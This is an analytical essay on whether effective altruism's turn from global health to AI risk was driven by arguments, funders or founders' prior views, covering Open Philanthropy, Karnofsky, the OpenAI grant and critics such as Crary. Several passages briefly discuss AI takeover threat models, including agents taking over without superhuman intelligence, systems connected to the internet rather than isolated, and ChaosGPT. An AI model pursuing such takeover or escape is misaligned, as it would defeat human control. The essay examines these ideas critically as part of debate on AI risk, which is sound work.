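# Was effective altruism's turn from global health toward AI risk driven by evidence or by funders?

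## How AI risk entered effective altruism, and the rival explanations

Effective altruism (EA), named in 2011, is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good per unit of money or time. It grew from two organisations that began in 2007. In New York, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left hedge-fund jobs to found GiveWell, which evaluates charities and directs donations mainly to global health programmes. In Oxford, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income. Ord relaunched it in 2009 with William MacAskill, then a graduate student, when the pledge was explicitly to fight poverty in developing countries. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice, in 2011, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) brought the Oxford groups together in 2012.

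Early effective altruism relied mostly on arithmetic. In September 2015, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan relayed a typical calculation in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her London Review of Books review of MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*. MacAskill estimated that $3,400 given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies insecticide-treated bed nets, saves one life. A financier who gave the foundation $50,000 a year for 40 years could therefore expect to save around 580 people.

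Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is the largest source of EA funds. With its support, GiveWell started a side project in 2011 to look for causes that were riskier and less proven but might have much larger payoffs. That project became Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that advises Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy split from GiveWell in 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

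AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It is a kind of existential risk, a term for risks of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential. Many people who prioritize AI risk are longtermists, who hold that effects on the very long-term future are a key moral priority or, in the strong form of the view, the most important one. AI risk and global health are now EA's two top-rated causes.

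The turn from global health to AI risk could mean a change in what members believe, what leaders believe, where the money goes, or which careers the movement recommends, and these need not change together. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* says the organisation's ranking has "shifted dramatically" from its 2009 starting point of global poverty. Mollie Gleiberman's *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), written while she was a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, finds AI and existential risk at the top of that ranking from 2016, the year Open Philanthropy also made AI safety a priority. The changes in career advice and funding can therefore be dated fairly clearly, but the change in beliefs is harder to date. A movement's average opinion can change a great deal without anyone changing their mind, if the newcomers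 differ from the people who leave.

### Four explanations

| Explanation | What caused the turn | What the record should contain if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Arguments and events convinced people | Dated changes of mind that come before the money and follow news of AI progress |
| Donor steering | People and organisations followed the preferences of those who paid | Attention that rises after money arrives and fades when it leaves |
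| Selection | Donors made the people and ideas they already liked grow | Funded groups that expand while few individuals convert |
| Prior commitment | Key founders cared about AI risk from the start | Concern about AI among the founders at the outset, and a later change mainly in what the public saw |

More than one of these explanations can be true, of different people or of the same person. Steering and selection are especially hard to separate from outside. A grant database has the same kind of entry for a researcher who takes up AI safety because a grant is on offer as for one who always wanted to work on it and finally gets a grant. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, combined the two explanations in an interview for MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* in October 2022. Kemp described selection when he said that a few key funders "either consciously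 or unconsciously select for the ideas that most resonate" with what they want. He then described steering, adding that people have to speak the funders' language to rise and to get more funding.

Knowing which explanation is right would not settle whether the turn was a good idea. A belief can have a disreputable cause and still be true. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its maker paid for a holiday may still be prescribing the right drug. People can also change their minds sincerely, and on a known date, for bad reasons. But the cause does affect how much weight to give agreement among researchers. If hundreds of them think AI risk is serious, and a handful of donors decided which researchers would have jobs, then the number who agree is much weaker evidence than it looks, and one has to assess the arguments themselves.

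### The idea before the movement

Worry about AI is older than EA. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. An online community, the rationalists, later formed around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Gleiberman found that by 2002, five years before GiveWell was founded, the institute's supporters were already using utilitarian calculations to argue that donating towards its goals would save the most lives per dollar.

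The philosophical side came from Nick Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom made the argument longtermists have relied on since. If people eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, an enormous number could live there (Bostrom's figure was 10^23 at any one time, without counting minds run on computers). Although this seems to give utilitarians a reason to hurry technology along, Bostrom concluded that they should give priority to reducing existential risk. A delay would lose only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would lose all of it, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

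Ord recalls in the acknowledgments of *The Precipice* (2020) that Bostrom probably introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003. Gleiberman documents that the two were writing together by 2004, that Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in 2007 when the plan for Giving What We Can took shape, and that Bostrom helped draw the charity's first logo. Others around the founding also took an early interest in existential risk or the far future. Jason Matheny, whom Ord credits with the idea of comparing charities by public-health measures, was arguing in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives. In 2007 Carl Shulman, who later became influential behind the scenes, posted an agenda on a utilitarian forum. Gleiberman calls it virtually identical to today's longtermist agenda. Nick Beckstead co-founded the first American chapter of Giving What We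 Can in 2010 and finished a dissertation in 2013 called *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*.

This is strong evidence of prior commitment among the people around Oxford, but it doesn't cover GiveWell, whose founders do not appear in this early record as supporters of the idea. Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012 and changed his position only later. Because he went on to run Open Philanthropy, the part of the turn that involved the most money must have another explanation.

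The early texts also contain some evidence of persuasion. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that new effective altruists tend to arrive caring about poverty or animals, then hear the case for existential risk, and "often are convinced by the arguments". Critics quote this to show that a leader knew where recruits would end up. It is equally a report of people changing their minds, written in the year CEA opened and four years before Open Philanthropy made AI a priority.

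### What the public heard

Gleiberman draws a harsher conclusion from the same material. She observed EA's public forums for four years and analysed 4,836 texts by its organisations, leaders, funders and members. She argues that the movement has always communicated in two ways, with a public-facing EA about poverty and a core EA about AI and the far future. In her account, both use the same words with different meanings. "Impartiality" tells newcomers to disregard how far away a child lives, while for insiders it means disregarding how far in the future a person lives. "Evidence" means randomised trials to newcomers and expected-value estimates to insiders. These estimates multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Because the vocabulary stays the same, Gleiberman argues, recruits move from the public-facing EA to the core in small steps without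 noticing a break.

Some of her examples are hard to explain away. Beckstead presented himself to journalists as a campaigner against global poverty while his academic work was about existential risk. When asked in 2018 about a fundraising group he had helped to lead, Jonas Vollmer said that it put long-term causes first but "it's just much easier to fundraise for poverty charities". Even Peter Singer, the philosopher whose arguments about distant strangers inspired the pledge, seems to have missed what was going on. In his 2015 book on EA, he treats existential risk as a topic for the more philosophically minded members and tells readers to "never mind" if such discussions lead in strange directions.

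The claim of a deliberate strategy from the beginning is weaker. Gleiberman's evidence that founders cared about existential risk runs from 2003 to 2013, but her evidence that CEA planned to move people along a "funnel", from a wide audience to a committed core, comes from CEA documents of 2017 to 2019. By then, CEA may well have been describing a drift from poverty to AI that it had already seen among its members. Srinivasan also reports that MacAskill had committed to give away everything he earned above £20,000 a year, and Ord everything above £18,000, which would have been a large sacrifice for a cover story. Gleiberman writes that she doesn't doubt anyone's sincerity. This is slightly at odds with her companion working paper, *Effective altruism: doing transhumanism better*, which calls EA a "Trojan horse for transhumanism", the movement to enhance human beings by technology, and attributes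 that aim to EA's leaders and funders.

A milder version of the claim holds up and is still important. Many people joined, donated and wrote favourable articles based on an understanding of EA that several of its founders did not share. The later emphasis on AI looked to those people like a change in priorities, but part of the leadership was closer to revealing priorities it already had.

### Early money, and the warnings of 2015

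All of this had rich backers. Peter Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, was giving to Yudkowsky's institute by 2006, and MIT Technology Review lists the Thiel Foundation among MIRI's donors, together with Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Émile Torres, a longtermist turned critic, gives more detail on such backers' involvement in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Thiel gave the keynote at the 2013 Effective Altruism Summit. Tallinn co-founded two research groups on existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Bostrom's institute took large sums from both Tallinn and Musk.

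These gifts are a problem for the view that the idea spread on its merits and the money came afterwards. They do not fit donor steering very well either, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Ord held their views before any of these donors appeared, and nobody has produced evidence that Thiel or Tallinn changed those views. The donors selected people who already agreed with them, and their money kept a small group of believers employed long enough to be heard. This selection was under way years before Good Ventures spent much on AI.

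By the summer of 2015, outsiders could see the shift toward AI risk. Dylan Matthews, a journalist broadly sympathetic to the movement, described its main conference, EA Global, in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). The conference met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August. Matthews wrote that EA had begun with global poverty and was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research" to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several attendees called poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. Matthews attributed this to the movement's makeup. It was very white, very male and dominated by tech workers, and he wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that the way to save the world was to do computer science.

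A month later, Srinivasan drew on Matthews's report to complain that people can use a method this flexible to tell themselves "exactly what we want to hear". She named Thiel, Tallinn and Musk as major funders of existential-risk research and asked who would not want to believe that their work had overwhelming humanitarian significance. On her account, the philosophers' conclusion was already welcome in Silicon Valley because it was flattering, so nobody there had to steer them toward it with bribes.

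Some members thought Matthews had exaggerated. Jeff Kaufman had argued at the same conference for putting global poverty first, and posted the text as *Why Global Poverty?* (2015). A group of effective altruists replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the criticisms deserved to be taken seriously, but that the movement had always been about challenging received wisdom.

AI was prominent enough at EA's flagship event to alarm a friendly reporter before Good Ventures had provided most of its AI funding. Open Philanthropy had contributed about $1.2 million to a Future of Life Institute grant programme that summer, but it didn't make AI safety a priority until 2016, and its much larger AI grants came in that year and the next. If donors influenced the attendees, either they were other donors or the attendees were guessing that grants would come. However, attendees of a conference at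 Google were a poor sample of the movement, whose ordinary members were mostly giving to malaria charities.

Matthews also attacked the reasoning used to justify the focus on AI risk. The argument he kept hearing started from Bostrom's estimate that 10^52 future lives are possible if people master travel between the stars and learn to run human minds on computers. Bostrom wrote that even if this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times a billion lives. (In fact, 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 gives 10^30 lives, ten billion times Bostrom's figure, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Matthews objected that nobody knows the probabilities. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the chance of doom by 10^-17, which would make it a wonderful donation, or by something like 10^-66,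 which would make it worthless.

Scott Alexander, the best-known rationalist blogger after Yudkowsky, replied on 12 August in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015). Alexander argued that nothing anyone deals with has a probability of 10^-66. To describe an event about that unlikely, he had to imagine an AI researcher who wins the lottery twice running and then, when about to switch on a hostile superintelligence, is swept up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. Giant asteroids are far likelier than that, and Bostrom's argument covers them too. Alexander added that people worried about AI seldom rely on tiny probabilities. Matthews had found otherwise. In a passage that reappears in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021), he calls the appeal to very, very small chances the "common response" he got. The two may have been describing different people.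 But the better case for AI risk does not depend on numbers like 10^52. Ord later put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten, and if that is even roughly correct, the danger to people alive today is reason enough to worry. People still dispute whether the estimate is roughly correct and whether donations can change the risk.

### The argument from ancestry

The most sweeping later critique treats EA as one of a group of related ideologies. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the journal First Monday in 2024, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Torres group transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. They ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system more intelligent than anything yet seen. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* from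 DAIR, Gebru's institute, they answer that the values behind much of this effort descend from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. They also name the billionaires who fund the bundle, but they allow that not everyone working in AI holds these views, as Jaiswal (2025) notes in a summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

Torres and Gebru are largely right about the more recent intellectual ancestry, as the links between Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the founders of EA show. But that ancestry doesn't support the conclusions they draw from it, because people with the same intellectual ancestors can want opposite things. Torres and Gebru place both Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in the bundle, yet Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delaying it would cause deaths. A shared ancestry therefore does little to explain why Karnofsky, or a student who joined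 in 2016, came to care about AI. It does even less to show that they were wrong, since whether an advanced AI system would escape human control depends on the system.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on genealogy. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they point out that engineers can test a system built for a specific use, but nobody can properly test the safety of something as undefined as AGI. They therefore question building it at all, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to most of the companies they criticise.

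## The reasons leaders and donors gave, and how they have held up

Holden Karnofsky knew the argument about AI risk from 2007, publicly rejected it in 2012 and had accepted it by early 2015. He gave his reasons in a long personal document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), which summarizes that document, calls this change of mind "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to work on AI. If persuasion explains the part of the turn that involved the most money, the evidence should be in Karnofsky's account of why he changed his mind.

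### Karnofsky's change of mind

In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld met several people who knew Yudkowsky's ideas, including Carl Shulman. Karnofsky found the ideas fascinating. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would have goals people liked. But he felt unqualified to judge further, and almost nobody with relevant expertise backed MIRI. He took the lack of expert support to mean that the experts had a good rebuttal and weren't bothering to publish it.

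By 2011 GiveWell was considering causes beyond proven charities, and people kept asking about donations to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. After many conversations with MIRI's supporters, Karnofsky (2012) offered a tentative rebuttal to their case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He distinguished tools, which work out the best action and display it, from agents, which also carry it out. Google Maps is a tool because it shows the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. He argued that nearly all existing software worked as a tool, that powerful AI probably could too, and that MIRI was increasing the danger by planning for agents. He also thought MIRI was badly run and lacked impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel, but from what he had heard Thiel say, he suspected that Thiel disagreed with MIRI's main claims.

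Karnofsky accepted much of MIRI's case in this critique. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched on an all-powerful agent that MIRI had designed to be friendly, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He also called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. He already thought such an agent would be dangerous, but he doubted that AI had to take that form, or that MIRI's theories would help if it did.

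Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues had no particular reason for dismissing the risks, and were mostly uninterested in them or afraid of looking unserious. Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation in January 2014. In June he wrote that his best guess was that the field was neglecting a real problem, and that he hoped to make it a priority if so.

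Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* before it was published. He thought it was a clearer version of what MIRI had been saying for years, and expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning AI's values with people's was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the rebuttal he had assumed existed did not, and that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He did not read the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom.

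### What kind of evidence this was

Most of the evidence Karnofsky cited was about experts and only indirectly about AI. He had taken the experts' silence as a sign that they had a rebuttal, until he learned that they had hardly thought about the question. That was a good reason to stop deferring to them, but it doesn't show that the argument for AI risk was right, since it could still have flaws that they hadn't looked for.

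The same problem affects the conversations Karnofsky held before making AI a priority. His *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports that Open Philanthropy asked for 35 conversations with AI researchers, made an effort to include sceptics, and had held 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than it expected. However, a few prominent researchers who were probably sceptical declined to talk, and most who did talk had spent little time on the subject, so their general support was weak evidence, much like the earlier silence.

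Deep learning gave Karnofsky evidence about AI itself. He learned more about it and about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. With these methods, it seemed easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool, and it seemed very hard to see how a system had reached its answer. Both points counted directly against the argument he had made in 2012.

Karnofsky's third reason was his growing trust in the EA community, and this reasoning was partly circular. He gave AI risk more credence because he had come to think that effective altruists reasoned carefully, and one of his main reasons for thinking so was that they had taken up AI risk early. He said himself that his changes of view had driven one another. He also trusted the community because Open Philanthropy's own research had favoured two more of its causes, farm animal welfare and pandemic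 preparedness, though quite a few Open Philanthropy staff belonged to the community by then. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had written the dissertation on the far future. Karnofsky judged the effect of his social circle to be "relatively minor", although he listed the risk of an "echo chamber" among his reservations about the new priority.

Karnofsky's account is better evidence of what caused the change than most. He was retracting a view he had defended at length in print, and his statement of June 2014 came before Open Philanthropy's first grant for AI safety. No evidence has emerged that anyone who paid him wanted the change. The obvious worry is his family ties to AI companies. By March 2017 he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Daniela is president and Karnofsky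 took a job in 2025.

Anthropic did not exist until 2021, so a financial stake in it cannot have changed Holden Karnofsky's mind in 2014. Friends could still have influenced him, and the only evidence of how much they did is his own estimate. The stake matters much more for what he says now. When asked about it in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that the concern was legitimate and that listeners should not trust people at AI companies, including him.

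### The donors followed

Cari Tuna came to effective giving through global poverty. According to *Cari Tuna*, a biographical article on an EA site, she first read about GiveWell in Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save*, and she and Dustin Moskovitz met Karnofsky shortly afterwards. In Stanford PACS's 2026 interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she said that for most of her time in philanthropy her heart was in global health. When Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, she was glad somebody was working on it but did not feel the urgency. She credited her change of mind to the accumulating evidence of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it, rather than to any single argument.

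Moskovitz was more dismissive. He had been an investor in the AI company Vicarious since 2012, and when effective altruists raised the danger he thought it was "sci-fi". He assumed developers would keep a powerful system off the internet and turn it off if it misbehaved. He recalled this in October 2025, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. Even in the era of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, he was saying that language models couldn't do maths and would never scale. He later reviewed his predictions and found them wrong. He now expects very powerful AI soon and is an observer on Anthropic's board.

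The order of events counts against the idea that donors steered the turn, because they funded it before they believed in it. Open Philanthropy made AI a priority in 2016 and gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, while one of its two main donors thought the technology would stall and the other cared mostly about global health. These are recollections, and donors like to appear open-minded, but people rarely invent a story in which they were wrong for years about a cause they were funding. The adviser persuaded the donors, or at least got them to trust his judgement. Grantees were in a different position, because they faced a rich funder who had already made up his mind.

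### Oxford and 80,000 Hours

Ord's mature argument is in *The Precipice*. He starts from a common view among AI researchers that there is roughly an even chance this century of AI that outperforms people at almost every task. If that happens, he argues, it would not be very surprising if AI systems ended up controlling the future, since researchers don't know how to align them with human values. He puts the overall chance of catastrophe from AI at one in ten, which implies about a one in five chance once such AI exists. Some expert opinion supports the even chance of building such AI, but the one in five estimate is mainly Ord's judgement.

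MacAskill relies more on moral philosophy. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that people now can make their lives go better. The dangers he connects with AI include extinction and the possibility that whoever controls the first very capable systems, or the systems themselves, could fix the world's values permanently. MacAskill writes that he came to accept longtermism slowly, which fits his 2012 remark about how new members are persuaded.

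80,000 Hours already ranked AI first, and in 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on helping people manage the arrival of artificial general intelligence, though it would keep its older advice online. It said it made the change because such AI might arrive by 2030. Open Philanthropy was its largest funder, so their agreement doesn't count as two independent judgements, but it doesn't prove that the funder steered 80,000 Hours either. The founders of 80,000 Hours had worked alongside Ord and Bostrom's circle for years before Open Philanthropy had a view on AI, and they had the same news about AI as everyone else.

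### Does the case need longtermism?

Two posts from 2022 argued that the case for working on AI risk doesn't depend on concern for future generations. In *Long-Termism vs. Existential Risk*, Scott Alexander wrote that a thoughtful person who cares only about the near future would rarely act differently from a longtermist, because an existential catastrophe might kill people who are alive now. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*. He argued that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within our lifetimes, it deserves attention whatever one thinks about future generations. Critics reply that spending money on a large risk can still be a poor use of it if the spending does little to reduce the risk.

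If a project cut the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, it would save an expected 800 of the 8 billion people alive today. A good global health charity that saves a life for $5,000 would need $4 million to save as many. The project is therefore the better buy if it costs less than $4 million, even if future generations are given no weight.

The two sides disagree about whether $4 million buys that reduction. If the total risk from AI is one in ten, as Ord estimates, the project has to remove a millionth of it, which sounds achievable for a decent research group, but if the total risk is one in a thousand, the project has to remove a ten-thousandth of it. Nobody has measured how any grant changes the probability of extinction, so both sides are relying on intuition about very small fractions.

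Work on AI can also backfire. Safety research might, for example, give developers false confidence or draw attention away from a better approach. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that for anyone trying to improve the very long-run future, the odds that a given project helps rather than harms were "worse than 51/49". If the odds were exactly 51 to 49 and the harm would be as large as the help, the expected benefit would be only a fiftieth of the effect, and a $4 million project would have to shift the risk by one in 200,000 to match the health charity.

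Karnofsky thought odds of 60 to 40 were more reasonable for narrower aims. If those odds apply to protecting people alive today, a shift of one in two million is enough. Setting longtermism aside therefore makes the benefit enormously smaller, but it also makes it easier to tell whether a project helps. The case can hold without longtermism if the risk is several per cent and grants noticeably affect it. If either the risk or the effect of grants is much smaller, the case depends on counting future generations.

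In 2013 Singer wrote an essay with Beckstead and a third author in favour of doing more to prevent extinction. But in *The Hinge of History* (2021), he objects to treating extinction as the overriding concern. He argues that, on that view, today's poverty seems almost insignificant compared with trillions of possible future lives, and almost any measure that improves the odds of survival seems justified. He had seen political movements excuse present suffering for the sake of a promised future. His objection is to strong longtermism and does not apply to the example above, which counts only people who exist.

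The philosopher David Thorstad, who has also written about the influence of the movement's funding, argues that published estimates of existential risk often rest on thin evidence and look inflated once someone examines the proposed mechanism closely. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he disputes the idea that AI able to improve AI will set off runaway growth in intelligence. His reasons are that research ideas get harder to find as a field advances, that the slowest step in a process limits the whole, and that enormous increases in computing power have tended to bring much smaller gains in ability.

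If Thorstad is right, some of the most alarming scenarios are unlikely, but the case for worry does not depend on runaway growth. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky argues that AI systems could take over even if they were no smarter than humans. Ord's estimate of one in ten requires only that AI come to outperform people at most things. Thorstad's doubts about how anyone arrives at a number like one in five are harder to answer.

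### What AI progress has settled

Many effective altruists believe that events since ChatGPT's release in 2022 have vindicated them. They have been proved right about some things, but this belief combines three separate claims: that capable AI agents would come soon, that they are likely to cause a catastrophe, and that EA's grants have made a catastrophe less likely.

They were right about the first, and most of their critics were wrong. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. He defined this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. That hasn't happened yet, and the forecast has ten years left. But people who called the idea science fiction, as Moskovitz did, were wrong. By October 2025 Moskovitz was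 describing coding agents that split up a job and delegate the parts to other agents, and he said that all the AI labs were using Anthropic's models to write code. Agents have become much more capable since, and AI does a growing share of AI research, which makes self-improvement harder to dismiss than it was when Thorstad wrote.

Karnofsky's 2012 argument has held up especially poorly. Companies could have kept AI as a tool, and the first chatbots were close to being one, but they chose to build agents because agents are more useful. Karnofsky had considered this possibility and replied that a programmer who did it would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed". Moskovitz's old assumption that developers would isolate a dangerous system has held up no better. He told Stratechery that the very first thing they did was connect it to the internet, and somebody soon set up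 an agent called ChaosGPT with the goal of destroying the world.

The second claim is still open. Capable agents are a precondition for the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Bostrom described, so their arrival should somewhat raise anyone's estimate of its likelihood. But today's systems differ from the ones MIRI had in mind, which would maximise an explicit goal. Karnofsky said in 2025 that companies were getting further than he had expected by training AI on short tasks with checkable answers, and that AI might become good enough to automate research without developing a goal of taking over. He still thought the world was handling the technology about as badly as it could, and gave roughly even odds of a good outcome if that continued. In 2016 he had thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely because he expected people to take precautions, and he has become more pessimistic mainly because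 of how people have behaved.

### The OpenAI grant

Correct forecasts don't support the third claim, because someone can foresee a danger and still make it worse. Critics say Open Philanthropy (2017) did this with its $30 million grant to OpenAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed a larger grant for general support, $10 million a year for three years, with a board seat for Karnofsky. It expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks.

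The personal ties between Open Philanthropy and OpenAI looked bad even then. Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to the Amodeis. It also disclosed that its technical advisers included Dario Amodei and another of Karnofsky's housemates, both OpenAI researchers. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that what OpenAI really got was public approval from a leading safety funder, and called the exchange "mutual validation". Later that year Open Philanthropy gave MIRI, which Karnofsky thought was by then better run, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI.

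Critics add that the money and the approval helped OpenAI speed up a dangerous race. Defenders answer that OpenAI had other wealthy backers and would have gone ahead anyway, perhaps turning to investors a little sooner. That is plausible, but if OpenAI could easily manage without the money, it also had little reason to defer to Karnofsky, who joined its board as part of the grant. Open Philanthropy had said it would judge the grant partly by whether it concretely changed what OpenAI did. Board discussions are private, and the public record doesn't show any decision that Karnofsky changed.

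Later events cast doubt on the idea of steering a company from its board. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues to start a competitor, Anthropic. In November 2023, after Karnofsky had left the board, it dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become less positive about unusual governance structures as a way to restrain AI companies.

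Global health charities would have saved about 6,000 people with the $30 million granted to OpenAI, at $5,000 a life. To do as well for people alive today, the grant had to lower the chance of human extinction by about one in 1.3 million. It could easily have lowered or raised the chance by that much, and the available evidence isn't precise enough to tell which.

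## The case that money and insiders steered the movement

Some critics who say that money drove the turn mean that wealthy people already liked longtermism and funded more of it (selection). Others mean that researchers and charities changed their work to please a funder (donor steering). A few claim only that donations made the subject look more respectable than it was. Critics rarely mean that a donor ordered anyone to change causes.

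### Ideas that suit the rich

The philosopher Alice Crary makes the broadest version of the argument. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary 2023), she argues that longtermism has succeeded financially because it fits existing economic arrangements, not because its moral theory is good. In her view, longtermists don't criticise the economy in which their donors made their fortunes, and they invite those donors to see themselves as saviours of the world. Her main example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, but not the deeper social change she thinks is necessary, and they rank AI and engineered pathogens as more urgent. Crary suspects that AI ranks so high partly because it looks like a problem longtermists have the tools to fix.

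Crary's claim is mainly about selection. She accepts that many longtermists are sincere, donors included, and doesn't describe anyone changing their views to please a donor. Her claim plausibly explains why rich people gave, but it explains the turn to AI risk less well. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary 2021) had already made nearly the same claim about EA as a whole, including its work on poverty and animals. If malaria nets suited the rich as well as AI safety did, their preferences can't explain why the movement moved from one to the other. Crary would have to show that AI safety suited them better. That may be true of donors like Tallinn, but Tuna preferred global health for years and Moskovitz thought the danger was science fiction.

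In an April 2026 talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary added a chronology and concluded that "Longtermism comes before not after EA". In the 1990s, Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both on an email list run by the Extropians, a group of transhumanists. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Yudkowsky posted about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took that name, and Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009.

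These dates add to the evidence for prior commitment and make it less likely that later donors created the turn. Good Ventures and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who became EA's second major donor in 2022, could only affect how far the ideas spread. Crary also says that EA got its talent for fundraising from its AI connections. This is wrong about the largest donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, who came to EA through Singer's book and GiveWell.

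Crary also claims in the talk that longtermism gives AI companies moral cover. If building artificial general intelligence is humanity's most important philanthropic project, the harm that today's systems do can seem minor. She points to Musk, who has described his businesses as philanthropy and called *Astronomical Waste* probably the most important paper ever written. This claim is weaker than the one about selection, because a company can find an idea useful without having caused anyone to believe it. It also fits only some of the people who worry about AI, since Yudkowsky wants the companies' research stopped.

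### Animal charities

The critics' clearest examples of steering come from animal advocacy. Crary wrote in 2021 that EA-guided ratings groups had become "king-makers" there. They elevated the organisations they judged effective, caused others to lose part of their funding, and pressured still others to change their missions to qualify. Advocates often kept quiet about their objections because they feared alienating funders.

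Animal Charity Evaluators, one such ratings group, gave nine organisations one of its top two ratings for 2019. At least eight of them concentrated on farm animals, and six of those eight worked mainly on better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator favoured farm animals because 3,400 of them are killed for every dog or cat put down in a shelter, while groups that help farm animals get a small fraction of donations to animal causes. Crary complains that such ratings favour results that are quick and easy to measure, and so leave the industry itself in place.

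In 2023 Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen published *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, a collection of criticisms by scholars and activists. Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, for instance, describe campaigns for meat substitutes that many people in poor American neighbourhoods and rural Brazil cannot afford or find in shops. A sympathetic *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* criticises the contributors for repeating the same worries briefly and rarely developing them.

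The book is weakest on what would have happened without EA. A commenter in *How prominent is EA in animal advocacy*, a forum discussion, thought the book explained very well how advocates feel but often wrongly assumed that EA's money would otherwise have gone to existing projects such as sanctuaries and vegan food banks. Crary herself says that EA brought substantial new funding to animal advocacy. If sanctuaries would never have received that money, they didn't lose it to EA, though they may still have to compete with better-funded groups for staff and attention.

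Animal advocacy shows how funders could steer a movement, with charities changing their missions to meet funders' criteria. But many animal charities existed before EA's money came, whereas AI safety was a tiny field when its large donors arrived. Those donors could fund new organisations run by people who already agreed with them, rather than getting existing ones to change their missions. The closest parallel would be an EA group that had worked on poverty and took up AI to get a grant. The book discusses longtermism only in a coda, so it isn't a good source for such examples.

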